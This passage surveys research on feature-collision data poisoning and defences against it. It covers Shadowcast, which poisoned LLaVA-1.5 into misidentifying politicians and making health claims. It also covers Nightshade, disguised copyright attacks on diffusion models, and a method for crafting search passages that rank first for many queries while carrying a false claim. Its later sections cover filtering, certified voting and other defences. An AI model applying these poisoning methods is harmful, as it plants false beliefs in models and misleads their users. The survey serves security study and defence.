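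*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) made the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden in photographs. It used the bounded collision attack, altering photographs of Biden by at most 8 steps per colour value until the encoder gave each one nearly the same output as a photograph of Trump.

Each altered photograph came with an accurate description that mentioned Biden. Someone checking the data would see a picture of Biden with matching text, but the language model learned to write "Biden" when it received vectors typical of Trump.

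The victim trained on 3,500 clean picture descriptions plus the poison. With 30 poison examples, the attack succeeded on more than 60% of new photographs. With 50, or 1.4% of the data, it succeeded on over 95% of the Trump photographs and over 80% of those in a second task, which aimed to make the model mistake a check-engine light for a low-fuel light. Making one poison image took 86 seconds on average.

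Neither the model nor the attacker had seen the test photographs before. The basic collision attack on classifiers, by contrast, mostly failed when the researchers merely mirrored the target image. The difference probably arises because the attacker paired the poison examples with many different photographs of Trump, which together covered the region of feature space where such photographs lie. The clean data may also have helped, because it consisted of general descriptions and so probably contained few correctly described photographs of Trump to counteract the poison.

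The attack can also plant an opinion. In two further tasks, the poisoned model described junk food as healthy and video games as good for children's physical health. However, a model trained only on clean data also made the claim about video games for about half of the pictures.

To test transfer, Xu and colleagues made the poison with InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2, whose vision encoders differ from LLaVA-1.5's. The attack succeeded less often overall, but the researchers still considered it potent. Adding poison examples raised the success rate in every case except the junk-food task with MiniGPT-v2. When the attacker knew the encoder, the attack remained effective in three of the four tasks after JPEG compression, which discards fine detail from the training images.

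### Image generators and their fixed encoders

Stable Diffusion and its relatives are latent diffusion models. An encoder compresses each training picture into a smaller set of numbers, its latent. A second network, often a U-Net, learns to produce new latents from noise and a text prompt, and a decoder turns those into pictures. Developers train the encoder and decoder first, then leave them fixed.

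When the owner of a generator retrains the U-Net, the encoder stays the same, so the collision survives. The attacker therefore avoids the problem that end-to-end retraining causes with classifiers, where the feature extractor changes too.

Nightshade, a poisoning tool for text-to-image models, uses collisions to break the link between a word and what it depicts. Each poison image matches its caption to a human viewer, but the encoder gives it the latent of something else. Fewer than 100 of these images were enough to control what Stable Diffusion XL drew for a chosen prompt. So few can be enough because the poison competes only with training images related to the targeted concept. There are typically only thousands of those, even in a training set of billions.

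Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models*, used the same method for the opposite purpose. They wanted the generator to reproduce a particular picture that nobody could find by looking through its training data. Write E for the encoder, c for the copyrighted picture, b for an innocent-looking base picture and x for the disguise. The attacker minimises:

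α D₁(b, x) + ‖E(c) − E(x)‖

D₁ measures how different two pictures look, and the weight α has the same role as β in the original collision attack.

The researchers tested the disguises with textual inversion, which teaches a generator a new "word" from a few pictures without changing the generator's weights. The generator learned the letter "A" from four disguised photographs of a water bottle, though the letter was not visible in any of them, and it learned van Gogh's *Sunflowers* from three disguised drawings of houses.

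However, the drawings' backgrounds were blurred copies of the paintings, and the attack failed with a white background. This may be because a decoder has to rebuild the picture from its latent, so the latent must preserve colours and layout, whereas a classifier's extractor can discard much of that. An attacker who wants to reach a distant latent therefore probably has to start from a picture with similar colours.

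Textual inversion trains only on the disguises, but Lu and colleagues also ran a harder test in which they mixed disguises into ordinary data. They took five photographs of faces, hid a red "A" in each, and added 20 copies of every disguise to 1,000 clean faces. After training on this mixture, the generator put the symbol in 3 of 20 new faces. The disguises made up an eleventh of the data, so a generator that drew the symbol as often as it occurred in the latents would have put it in about two of the 20. The hidden symbol seems to have worked about as well as a visible one would have, although 20 pictures are too few to be sure.

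In all these experiments the attacker and the victim used the same encoder, so the researchers did not test what happens to a disguise when the encoders differ.

### From one generator to another

Research on protecting pictures offers some indirect evidence. Tools such as PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze make faint changes to a picture so that others can't easily edit it or imitate its style with a generator. Like collisions, they exploit the encoder. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) explains that one version of PhotoGuard makes the encoder map a picture to a misleading latent, and that part of Mist's objective pushes the latent away from the original. *CAT* (2025) examined nine protection methods with a bound of 16 steps, and all nine moved the latent further than random noise within the same bound did.

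The U-Net is much harder to fool than the encoder. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that the attack was far less effective when it altered the latents directly instead of going through the encoder. Diffusion models that work on pixels lack this encoder, which is the component that makes these attacks easy.

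Papers disagree on how well protections transfer between image generators. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) found that protections made on one of three Stable Diffusion versions (1.4, 1.5 and 2.1) lost little of their effect on the other two. *VOID* (2026) found that earlier methods lost much of their effect on unseen models, but that its own protections, computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5, transferred to version 2.1 and to two other models, DreamShaper and LCM.

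*VOID* attributes this to something that diffusion models have in common, but a simpler explanation may be that these models share an image encoder, or nearly do. The differences it lists between them are in their text encoders, community fine-tuning and distillation (training a fast model to copy a slower one), not their image encoders. If the image encoders are the same or nearly so, the tests provide little evidence about an attacker who doesn't know the encoder.

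The tests on newer model families are therefore more informative. Protections made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 also spoiled the output of two FLUX models, which use transformers, but they mostly caused wrong colours and distorted content rather than pure noise. *BlurGuard* (2025) found that protections made with Stable Diffusion 1.4 stayed competitive on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. They even worked on SimSwap, a face-swapping program that isn't a diffusion model.

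I consider this weak support for transferable collisions, because a protection succeeds if it ruins the output in any way, whereas a poisoner needs the image to land near one particular latent. If the same changes ruin one model's output with noise and another's with odd colours, they have presumably moved the latents to different places.

### Taking the changes out again

The owner of a generator can try to clean the pictures before training. Nightshade and similar tools are available to everyone, so Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, could make as many poisoned pictures as they needed. They used these to train a network to recognise the resulting patterns. The network detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones.

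LightShed can also undo the poisoning. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), the network suppresses a picture's content and amplifies the pattern of small changes, estimates those changes, and subtracts the estimate from the picture. An attacker with a private method would be harder to catch this way, because the defender would have no tool for making training examples. However, Foerster and colleagues report that a single model can recognise the patterns of several methods.

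*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) shows that a defender, or someone who wants to copy protected art, can also defeat the protection with ordinary image-editing models, and warns that better models may make the problem worse for artists. Another option is to use a more robust encoder, such as the one in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, which withstood both Mist and Glaze.

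The generator's own decoder is a good detector of disguised copyrighted pictures. An ordinary picture looks much the same after encoding and decoding, but a disguise has the latent of the hidden picture, so the decoder outputs the hidden picture. Lu and colleagues set an automatic threshold that caught every disguise and applied it to 100 ordinary photographs. It wrongly flagged none when the hidden content was a painting style, two when it was the sunflowers, and 42 when it was the small letter "A", which changes little of the picture. If the investigator already had the copyrighted picture, comparing latents found every disguise with no false alarms.

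The researchers also tried to evade the check by requiring disguises to look the same after decoding. These disguises passed inspection, but the generator no longer learned the symbol from them. For this kind of encoder, colliding in feature space and looking the same after decoding may be nearly contradictory requirements.

### Damaging a whole classifier

Self-supervised extractors learn from unlabelled pictures, and many people put a linear classifier on top of one. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an attacker can lower such a classifier's accuracy on all inputs. In the tests, the attacker knows the extractor's weights and the training data.

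Their most effective method for poison that still looks like ordinary pictures has three stages:

1. Choose weights for the linear classifier that perform badly.
2. Calculate feature vectors that would make training settle on those weights, by cancelling the pull of the clean data.
3. Alter real pictures until the extractor gives them those vectors, using the collision algorithm of Shafahi and colleagues.

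Stage 2 works almost perfectly, but stage 3 loses most of the gain. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the victim lost when the attacker added 3% poison, first as ideal vectors inserted directly into feature space, then as altered pictures.

| Extractor | Victim's task | Clean accuracy | Loss with ideal vectors | Loss with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 36.6 | 6.3 |
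| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 43.0 | 7.2 |
| Vision transformer, trained on ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 98.9% | 46.5 | 6.3 |
| CLIP image encoder (ResNet-50) | CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 43.0 | 7.1 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 79.9% | 38.0 | 6.7 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | Tissue scans | 79.1% | 50.0 | 15.3 |

CLIP is an encoder that OpenAI trained on captioned images. The tissue-scan task was the easiest to damage, and its images are the least like those the extractor learned from.

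From the second row down, the last column excludes poison pictures with abnormally large colour values. In the second row, 181 of the 1,500 poison pictures had such values, and excluding them reduced the drop in accuracy from 21.5 points to 7.2. An ordinary image file probably couldn't store such values, so the lower figure is more realistic.

Stage 3 gives poor results even though ordinary collisions are easy to produce. One difference is that an ordinary collision targets the vector of a real photograph, so at least one picture is known to produce it. Stage 2 calculates its vectors, and the extractor may not map any picture to them, let alone one that resembles the base example.

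In the same experiments, freezing the extractor helped protect the victim. The researchers tested "unlearnable examples", an attack that adds faint noise to every training picture so that a network learns to recognise the noise instead of the content. A network trained from random weights reached only 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10. One that retrained the pretrained extractor reached 69%, and a linear classifier on the frozen extractor reached 82%, 7.6 points below its accuracy without the attack. A frozen extractor can't learn to detect a new pattern, which probably explains the difference.

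### Misleading a learner that chooses its own data

In active learning, people label only the examples that a model is least certain about. This saves labelling work, but it also lets an attacker design examples to be selected. Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, altered pictures of many classes so that they all collided at the zero vector in feature space.

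Uncertainty means the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. At the zero vector, a linear classifier's weights contribute nothing and only each class's constant term remains. If the constants are equal, each of ten classes gets a probability of 10%. The attacker spreads the poison evenly across the classes, so labelling more of it doesn't push the classifier towards any one class. The classifier therefore stays uncertain about the poison and keeps selecting it for labelling.

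The learner began with 20 clean examples and requested 500 more from a pool that contained 500 poison examples. On STL10, a collection of small photographs, all 500 examples it requested were poison, although the pool held about eight times as many clean examples. Accuracy after labelling was 35%, compared with 86% without the attack.

Much of that loss may come from wasted labels rather than anything harmful the classifier learned, since it ended up with only 20 useful pictures. In a second test, a two-layer classifier selected poison 86% of the time, so it also obtained 70 clean pictures, and its accuracy fell only from 84% to 70%. Comparing the poisoned learner with one trained on the first 20 pictures alone would settle the question.

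Poisoned examples made up between 83% and 100% of the learner's label requests across two kinds of classifier and three datasets, one of which contained recordings of spoken commands. The attacker always knew the extractor, which was ResNet50 for pictures and YAMNet for sound. Retraining the extractor undid the attack completely, but Müller and Böttinger note that a learner at this stage has too few labels to do so safely.

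### Search needs no training at all

Many search systems use an embedding model, a text encoder, to turn each document and query into a vector, then return the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. An attacker who gets one passage into the collection can try to make its vector close to those of many queries. This doesn't require the victim to train on the passage or the attacker to move a decision boundary, and the poison takes effect as soon as the system indexes the passage.

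Suppose n queries have vectors q₁ to qₙ of length 1, and the system measures similarity by the dot product. A passage with vector p, also of length 1, has an average similarity to the queries of:

(1/n) Σ p·qᵢ = p·q̄

Here q̄ is the average of the query vectors. The best p points in the same direction as q̄, and its average similarity is then the length of q̄. If every pair of queries has similarity r, that length is:

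√((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

For 100 unrelated queries, with r = 0, the passage's similarity to each query is only 0.1, so one passage can't be close to all of them. For 100 queries on one topic, with r = 0.64, the similarity is about 0.80. If the best genuine document scores 0.75 for each of these queries, the attacker's passage comes first for all 100. An attacker who wants to cover several topics needs a separate passage for each. Unlike Bullseye Polytope, which centers the average of many poison examples on one target, this attack places a single poison example at the average of many targets.

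Text gives the attacker less freedom than pixels do. The attacker can't change a word by a small amount, so they have to replace whole words and check whether the text's vector moves closer to the target's. The resulting text may be nonsense, but that is a problem only if a person reads it.

An attacker who doesn't know the embedding model has no particular reason to expect that a nonsense passage exploiting another model's quirks will work on it. Ranking depends on which passages are nearest to a query, and Gröger and colleagues found that models tend to agree better on neighbours than on distances, but they measured ordinary inputs, so the finding may not apply to nonsense passages. Unlike someone poisoning images, the attacker can instead write a passage that really is about the queries, for example by copying likely questions into it, and then add the false claim. Any good embedding model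 should place that passage near the questions. This is not strictly a collision, because the passage's meaning matches its embedding, but it reaches the same place in the ranking without any knowledge of the encoder.

### How much do shared encoders help the attacker?

If most victims use one of a few public encoders, an attacker may not need collisions that transfer between encoders. There is good evidence that such reuse is common. ResNet50 comes with TensorFlow, and Müller and Böttinger assume the attacker knows the victim's extractor partly because such extractors are widely used. Xu and colleagues make the same argument about open vision encoders. Meta designed DINOv3 for this kind of reuse. The researchers in these studies also downloaded their encoders, including CLIP and the one in Stable Diffusion.

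None of this measures how concentrated the choice of encoder is. Researchers favour public models because others can repeat the experiment, so their choices are weak evidence of what companies use, and a company with a closed model may have trained its own encoder. Any estimate of how much reuse reduces the attacker's uncertainty is therefore an inference.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. If the attacker guesses the victim's encoder correctly with probability g, the expected success rate is:

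g × (rate on a known encoder) + (1 − g) × (rate on an unseen encoder)

In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, Bullseye Polytope succeeded on CIFAR-10 85% of the time when the attacker used the victim's encoder and 8.5% of the time when the attacker used a different one. At these rates, an attacker with a one-in-ten chance of guessing the encoder correctly would succeed about 16% of the time, and one with an even chance about 47%. Finding out which encoder the victim uses would therefore help far more than improving the attack. The attacker can also compute poison against several public encoders at once, although each added encoder makes the collision harder to achieve.

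The attacker has to guess the encoder's weights as well as its architecture, since Bullseye Polytope loses most of its success when only the weights change. A victim who downloads a popular encoder and leaves it frozen is fully exposed, while training the same architecture privately comes close to using an unknown encoder. An attacker who posts pictures online also can't control when someone collects them, and by then the victim may have moved to a newer encoder.

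## What can a defender do?

The victim can inspect its own feature space, while the attacker has to guess what it looks like. If a collision works against a frozen extractor, the training set contains an image labelled "ship" whose nearest neighbours in feature space are frogs. If an altered ship failed to transfer and still lies among the other ships, missing it usually does little harm.

### Filtering by neighbours

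Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, use this mismatch to filter the training data before the victim trains on it:

1. Compute the feature vector of every training image.
2. For each image, find the k images with the closest feature vectors.
3. Find the most common label among those k images.
4. Discard the image if its own label is different.

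Suppose five altered ships lie beside the target frog, and the clean images around them are all frogs. If k is 3, an altered ship's three nearest neighbours may all be other altered ships, in which case the filter keeps it. If k is 10, at most four of the neighbours are altered ships and the rest are frogs, so the filter discards it. As a rule, k should be about twice the number of poison examples.

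The victim doesn't know that number but can choose a large k. Peri and colleagues recommend one to two times the number of images in the largest class. With a much larger k, the neighbourhood includes other classes and the filter discards too many clean images. Accuracy fell sharply once k passed four times the class size.

The filter also needs enough frog images. Protection weakened when the training set had fewer than 70% as many frog images as images of each of the other classes. Duplicating the frog images until the classes were equal in size restored the protection.

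A simpler filter uses the class centroid, the average feature vector of all images with the same label. It discards a fixed share of each class, starting with the images farthest from the centroid. An altered ship whose features lie among those of frogs is far from the ship centroid, but so is an unusual clean ship. The filter also discards the same share of images when there is no poison.

Peri and colleagues tested both filters on two attacks. For the collision attack, they used 16 sets of 50 poison examples made with the faint overlay of the target, and the victim retrained a small AlexNet after filtering. For the Convex Polytope attack, they used 102 sets of five poison examples in the frog-and-ship setting, and the victims' networks had eight different designs.

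| Attack | Filter | Poison removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Neighbours, k = 5,000 | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Feature collision | Centroid | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% |
| Convex Polytope | Neighbours, k = 50 | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |
| Convex Polytope | Centroid | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99% |

The neighbour filter found over 99% of the poison in both tests, counting only poison sets that had succeeded without a defence. Those sets had presumably landed near the target in the victim's feature space, where the filter can find them, but they are also the ones a victim needs to stop. Even discarding a random tenth of the training data stopped a third of the successful Convex Polytope attacks.

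### More poison, and fewer frogs

Aghakhani and colleagues ran the neighbour filter against Bullseye Polytope, using 500 training images and averaging over eight victims.

| k | Success with 5 poison examples | Poison removed | Success with 10 poison examples | Poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.5% | – | 57.75% | – |
| 1 | 20.5% | 3.2 | 49.25% | 4.3 |
| 4 | 14.75% | 3.5 | 46.75% | 3.9 |
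| 10 | 0% | 5.0 | 26.5% | 6.5 |
| 16 | 0% | 5.0 | 8% | 8.9 |
| 22 | 0% | 5.0 | 0.25% | 9.9 |

The attack stopped working when k reached about twice the number of poison examples, as the voting argument predicts. At k = 10, the filter discarded about 26 images to remove five poison examples. With ten poison examples and k = 22, it discarded about 31. In both cases, about 21 of the discarded images were clean. The extractor probably places these images among the wrong class even without an attack. Losing them hardly affected average accuracy in the tests by Peri and colleagues, but it may matter more to a victim who cares about unusual images.

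The centroid filter worked less well. It had to discard a tenth of the training set to stop five poison examples and about a fifth to stop ten. Against 25 poison examples, half of the ship class, discarding 40% of the training set lowered the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%. That much poison pulls the ships' centroid toward the target, and every clean image the filter discards gives the remaining poison more influence.

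The neighbour filter fails when the poison examples outnumber the target's true class. Suppose 30 altered ships surround the target, and the training set contains only 20 frogs. Any neighbourhood that includes all of these images has more ships than frogs, and raising k adds images of other classes but no more frogs. Aghakhani and colleagues found that in this case most of the poison passed the filter and the attack still worked. Duplicating the frogs might help, since 50 copies would outnumber 30 ships, but Peri and colleagues tested duplication against only five poison examples.

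A target that belongs to none of the victim's classes causes a similar problem. When the target was a photograph of a flower and the poison class was "ship", there was no flower class to outvote the altered ships. The attack still succeeded 66% of the time at k = 50, which completely stopped it for an ordinary CIFAR-10 target. Stopping the flower attack required k above 150, which discarded more than 70 of the 500 images, 45 of them clean.

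### Comparing images with known poison

*SAGE* takes a different approach, which requires an expert to check a few training images and mark each one clean or poisoned. The CIFAR-10 tests used 22 checked images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, plus two poison examples. For every other training image, with feature vector z, the method computes a score:

score = Σⱼ gⱼ exp(τ · sim(z, zⱼ)) / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(z, zⱼ))

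The sums cover the 22 checked images. Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, and gⱼ is 1 for a poison image and 0 for a clean one. The scale τ determines how much more weight the most similar images get. The method discards any image that scores 0.5 or more.

For example, let τ be 13. An image with a similarity of 0.9 to both known poison examples and 0.6 to every clean one scores 0.83, so the method discards it. If its similarity to the poison were 0.7, it would score 0.27 and stay. (The paper lists a learned τ of about 13 in one table and 3.5 in another.)

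The extractor is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 to place images of the same class close together. Its weights stay fixed during cleaning, so they can't overfit to the 22 checked images.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker knew the victim's extractor and altered 500 of 50,000 images. Without cleaning, Bullseye Polytope nearly always succeeded and feature collisions sometimes did. With cleaning, each attack failed in all 60 trials, 20 at each of three perturbation bounds, which suggests a true success rate below about 5%. Cleaning removed at least 489 of the 500 poison examples on average, along with roughly 270 to 510 clean images. Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2 percentage points.

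Deep k-NN removed far less poison in the same tests, between 34 and 219 of the 500 examples on average, but it lowered both attacks' success rates to between 0% and 20%. Perhaps it caught the examples that were closest to the target, and the rest were too far away to do much harm.

The paper's results for gradient matching are harder to interpret. Accuracy fell by about five points even when Deep k-NN removed only 205 of the 50,000 images. That is far too few to explain the drop, so the networks with and without a defence may have been trained differently.

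On TinyImageNet, *SAGE* found only 126 of the 250 poison examples and lowered Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 30% to 10%. One possible reason is that its extractor was a ResNet-18 and the network under attack was a VGG16, whereas both were ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10.

The main practical difficulty is finding the first two poison examples. The paper cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poison examples of this general kind. The method therefore best suits a victim who has already uncovered part of an attack. The researchers did not test the method against an attacker who prepares for it, and neither did Aghakhani and colleagues when they tested the two older filters.

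### Making collisions less reliable

Some defences try to disrupt the poison without finding it. The easiest is data augmentation, in which the victim randomly crops and flips the training images, as many people already do to improve accuracy. The attacker computes a collision for one exact arrangement of pixels, so a crop or flip can move the altered ship's feature vector away from the target's.

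Augmentation during pre-training more than halved Convex Polytope's success rate in tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues. However, an attacker can prepare for augmentation, and doing so restored most of gradient matching's success in experiments by Geiping and colleagues. Neither group tested augmenting only the classifier's training images while the extractor stays frozen. Augmentation is worth using to improve accuracy, but a victim shouldn't rely on it for security.

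Adversarial training protects better but lowers accuracy more. Peri and colleagues gave the victim an extractor trained on images altered to fool it, with changes of up to 8 steps. This stopped 98.6% of the Convex Polytope attacks that had succeeded without it, but lowered average test accuracy from 94% to 85%.

Part of that protection may have come from the attacker using surrogates with ordinary training against an adversarially trained victim. Nanda and colleagues found that images that collide in an ordinary network seldom collide in an adversarially trained one. An attacker with adversarially trained surrogates might do better.

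### Votes that a few poison examples cannot change

Filters and augmentation offer no guarantee against a new attack, whereas a certified defence proves that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's prediction for a given input. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains such a proof by having separately trained models vote.

The victim can divide the training set into parts, train one model on each, and classify new images by a vote among the models. The part an image goes into depends only on the image itself. For instance, the victim can add up the image's pixel values, divide the sum by the number of parts, and use the remainder as the part number. Adding or removing one image therefore changes only one part, and so at most one vote.

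Suppose 50 models vote on the target, with 31 votes for "frog", 12 for "ship" and 7 for other classes. Each vote that moves from "frog" to "ship" reduces the frog's lead by two. After nine such changes the count is 22 to 21, and the answer is still "frog". A tenth would make it "ship". The number of changes the vote is certain to survive is:

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

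In this case it is 19/2, rounded down to nine. (If the victim's rule for breaking ties favours the runner-up, the lead counts as one vote smaller.)

Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it removes the original from one part and may add the altered version to another. So the vote is safe against nine added ships but only four altered ones, one fewer than the attacker uses in the frog-and-ship example. The guarantee doesn't depend on the attack method or on whether the attacker knows the victim's extractor. But if the models share an extractor, that extractor must be trained on data the attacker couldn't tamper with.

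When a defender splits the training set into parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote, each model has little data to learn from, which lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, the vote was right for 70% of clean test images, and half of all test images were both correctly classified and safe against nine added or removed training images. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 56% and the median guarantee fell from nine changes to five. Nine is very few out of 50,000 training images, and the benchmark attacks on networks trained from scratch use 500.

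A good borrowed extractor should help a great deal. Levine and Feizi also tested an attacker who can change only labels. Because the images could still be trusted, they trained one extractor on all of them without labels and fit a linear classifier to each part. Even with 1,000 parts of 50 images each, accuracy was 89%, and half of the test images were safe against 392 changed labels. If the extractor came from separate, trusted data, the same voting argument should guarantee safety against a similar number of added images. They didn't measure that case, which is the closest to a victim with a frozen public extractor.

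*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) offers a theoretical reason to expect this. The conjecture is that if a learner needs n clean examples to answer correctly, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poison examples, up to a constant factor. If it holds, partition voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided it uses the most data-efficient learner available. A better extractor reduces n, so the victim can divide the same data into more parts.

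### Recent guarantees

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calls partition voting the state of the art in certified defence against general poisoning. The basic proof assumes that a single bad example can change a model's vote. The paper instead calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into ten parts and using this calculation gave a median guarantee up to 26.5% larger than using 1,000 parts and the basic assumption. The method doesn't cover altered images, so it gives no guarantee against clean-label collisions.

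Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, use the fact that the attacker can alter each image only slightly. They train many models on random samples of the data with added noise, which can hide small changes. On MNIST, the guarantee was much larger when the total change to an image was limited to a length of 1 than when it was unlimited, but a limit of 2 gave almost none of that benefit.

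Collision attacks probably make larger changes to colour images than this method can handle. On CIFAR-10, Rose and Oprea's tests of backdoor attacks allowed a change of length 0.5. A bound of 8 steps on each of 3,072 colour values allows a length of up to 1.74, if values run from 0 to 1. The method also requires training 1,000 models for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for MNIST.

In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) obtained stronger results without voting when the training set was very small and the extractor was frozen. They used CLIP's image features and ten example images for each of five classes. To score a class, their method measures the new image's distance from each of the ten examples, discards the four largest and four smallest distances, and averages the other two. It then combines this average with the image's similarity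 to a text description of the class, which the attacker can't alter.

When any three of the 50 examples were poisoned, 96% of test images from CIFAR-FS, a dataset derived from CIFAR-100, were both correctly classified and provably safe with the trimmed average, compared with 60% with partition voting. With five poisoned, both methods fell to zero. The trimmed average discards four of a class's ten distances from each end, so if the attacker controls five, at least one can remain. These percentages come from only 50 test images per dataset, but the setting is close to the one in which collisions work best.

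Voting may also protect against more poison than the proofs cover. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), the attacker manipulated 10% of the preference data used to train OLMo-1B, a small language model, so that it would insert chosen names and topics into its answers. At a low sampling temperature, a vote among 20 models cut the attack's success rate from 9–36%, depending on the topic, to below 2%.

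That was a different attack, but splitting the data might be especially effective against polytope attacks, which need several poison examples to surround the target together. If the victim divides the data at random into 50 parts, there is an 81% chance that five poison examples all land in different parts, in which case no single model would train on more than one of them.

### A private or unusual extractor

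Collisions transfer poorly, so a victim could try to protect itself by keeping its extractor secret. In tests by Aghakhani and colleagues, keeping the weights private was enough on its own to stop most attacks when the attacker had one surrogate, and also using an unusual architecture added little protection.

This defense is less effective against an attacker with more surrogate models. With 18 surrogates, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded in at least a fifth of trials when the attacker and victim had no training photographs in common. The attacker did not try to discover the victim's extractor in any of these tests.

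An unusual architecture may help more when the victim retrains the whole network, as the polytope attacks' poor results against GoogLeNet suggest. But it has to differ greatly from the architectures of the attacker's surrogates, and the victim usually can't know which ones the attacker used.

A victim who trains a private extractor to keep it secret gives up the savings, and often the accuracy, of using a public one. If the secret leaks, the victim gets no warning that the protection is gone. A neighbour filter does not depend on secrecy, because it checks for collisions in whatever feature space the victim uses.

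A defender can also train classifiers on several different extractors and take a majority vote. If an attack had an independent 10% chance of fooling each of three classifiers, it would fool at least two of them 2.8% of the time. The real rate would probably be higher, because some targets are easy to attack on many extractors, and an attacker could include all three designs among the surrogates.
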